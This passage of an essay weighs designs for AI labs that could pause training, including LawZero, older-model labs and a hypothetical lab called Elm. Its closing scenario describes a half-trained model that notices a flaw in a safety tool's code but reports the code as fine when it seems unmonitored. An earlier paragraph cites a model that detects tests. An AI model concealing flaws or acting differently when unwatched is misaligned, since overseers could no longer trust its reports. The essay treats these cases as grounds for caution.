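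Irving's plan has the strong advantage of adding no competitor to the race, but the lab must judge whether its rivals are really following. Irving similarly points out that companies that promise to pause if others do would have to act on ambiguous evidence, which they don't usually do. If one rival stopped its largest training run while another only delayed a release, a lab that wanted to restart could say that its pause had failed.

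### Other kinds of lab

SSI is the closest existing company to a frontier lab without ordinary commercial pressure. Singh quotes its aim of "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It is also secretive, and candidates reportedly had to put their phones in a signal-blocking cage before an interview. But SSI plans to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead, not to pause by default, and its secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether safety is ahead.

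LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, wants to build an AI that makes predictions and explains evidence without having goals of its own. Most labs are instead building agents that act by themselves. LawZero's system, called Scientist AI, is also meant to act as a guardrail for other companies' models. In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical argument for the system's safety, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

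LawZero has no shareholders who would lose money if it stopped. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million. That would pay Anthropic's computing bills for about a day. LawZero may not need a frontier lab's budget to build a useful guardrail, but it would have little power to make other labs pause.

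LawZero may also face new pressure from governments, which are now its largest known funders. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* quotes LawZero as saying that its nonprofit form insulates it from "market and government pressures". But in LawZero (2026), the governments' ministers describe the money as a way to strengthen national AI capacity and help industry compete, so the governments might not welcome a long pause.

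A lab could also study only older models. Tyre guesses that researchers could learn most of what they want to know about how training shapes behaviour from models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The lab would need tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year instead of billions, so LawZero's new funding could probably cover at least a year. It would hardly add to the race, because far better models are free to download. It would still have to train its own models, since downloadable ones often come without the saved copies and data that Tyre's experiments require.

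A 2023 essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, gives a reason to doubt that a lab could do good alignment research on older models. It argues that the field did badly before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 because researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. A lab with GPT-4-level models would be much better off than those researchers, but some problems have emerged in newer models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Researchers may not be able to study that ability well in a model from 2023. A lab that works on older models looks like the best value for basic research, as long as someone else checks its results on current systems.

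A fourth kind of company would train no models and earn money by running existing ones for customers. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* points out that this business could continue as before during a training pause. The company might even benefit from an industry-wide pause, because its models would not go out of date. But it would have no say over training at other companies, so it is more useful as something a lab could turn into. One commenter on Tyre's essay thought a lab should be willing to lay off three quarters of its staff and survive this way.

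Governments could also run a laboratory themselves. Its researchers would have salaries instead of shares, and it could stop for a year without going bankrupt. But scientists at Los Alamos, which was also a public laboratory, kept working after Germany surrendered. A national AI laboratory might be just as reluctant to stop if its government feared China or wanted weapons. It would also be a very attractive target for thieves.

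An international laboratory would reduce the rivalry between its members, but sharing secrets among many countries would make them even easier to steal. Recent proposals have been for supervisory bodies rather than laboratories. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called in September for a world institution to oversee AI independently of the companies, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Sharma reports that the standards body Hassabis has proposed might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

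### One design, decision by decision

Elm is a hypothetical lab about three months behind the leaders. It takes in $3 billion a month, spends $2.8 billion and has $12 billion in reserve. Its founders combined Tyre's conditions with fixes to pay, governance and who has the authority to order a stop.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they gain or lose by stopping | Change proposed | How it could fail |
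|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt a run for three days | Any engineer working on it | May lose a manager's goodwill | No permission needed, and an outsider later checks the engineer's pay and promotion | Colleagues punish the engineer in ways nobody can measure |
| Declare a warning | An outside evaluator | Gains attention, may lose future work at Elm | An independent fund pays the evaluator, and an unclear result counts as a warning | Too many false alarms, so people stop listening |
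| Pause for months | A panel of five technical experts | No money at stake, but may lose friends and influence | No shares, fixed terms, and no job at Elm for three years afterwards | The panel hears only what Elm's staff tell it |
| Move computing to safety | The chief executive | Loses revenue and perhaps the lead | A published plan to move 60% of training computing | Staff relabel capabilities work as safety |
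| Stay or leave | Researchers | Lose their projects | Deferred cash instead of shares, and a pause role for everyone | A rival offers shares worth far more |
| Provide more money | Investors | Lose growth | A warning before they invest, and a large reserve | They refuse when the reserve runs low |
| Restart | The same panel | Ends the conflict with Elm's leaders | Conditions written down on the first day of the pause | The panel loosens the conditions as losses grow |

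The investors are probably the weakest part of this design, because Elm can choose its panel members and pay its staff differently, but it cannot make anyone fund a second year without a new model.

### A warning at Elm

In a routine test, a half-trained model checks the code of a safety tool. In 6 of 200 trials, it writes in its reasoning that the code has a flaw and then reports that the code is fine. This happens only when the test suggests that nobody is monitoring the model. Gita, a junior engineer, halts the run.

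1. On the third day, the outside evaluator finishes repeating the test and sees the same behaviour in 9 of 400 trials. The evaluator cannot tell whether the model is hiding the flaw or losing track of a long task. Under Elm's rule this counts as a warning, so the run stays stopped.
2. A week later, the model's builders present the evidence to the panel, along with their own best argument for stopping, and leave the room. The panel votes four to one for a three-month pause in all frontier training. Elm may restart when researchers can explain the behaviour and have removed it in tests that the builders have not seen.
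3. Within a month, Elm has moved 60% of its training computing to safety and uses the rest to serve customers. The chief executive publishes the result, gives rivals the test and asks the government for a coordinated pause. Two rivals find similar behaviour and stop training. A third finds nothing and continues.
4. By the end of the third month, Elm's revenue has fallen to $2.2 billion a month and it has spent about $1 billion of its reserve. Forty of its 600 researchers have joined the third rival. Those who remain have traced about half of the cases to a badly designed reward, but cannot explain the others.

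The chief executive now asks to restart, pointing out that the third rival never stopped. Under a rule like Irving's, the panel might agree. That rule makes sense for a pause meant to persuade other labs, because the pause has failed if they ignore it. But Elm stopped because of a possible fault in its own model, and the rival's decision to continue doesn't fix that. The panel extends the pause by three months and allows one small run to test a new reward.

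At a loss of $600 million a month, the remaining $11 billion would last about 18 months. But at the end of the fifth month, the third rival releases a much better model, and Elm's revenue drops to $1.5 billion a month, leaving it with less than eight months of money. If its suppliers release it from enough of its computing contracts, Elm can survive by cutting staff and serving its existing models, but it would no longer be a frontier lab. Only a government or an agreement among the labs could stop the rival that is still training.
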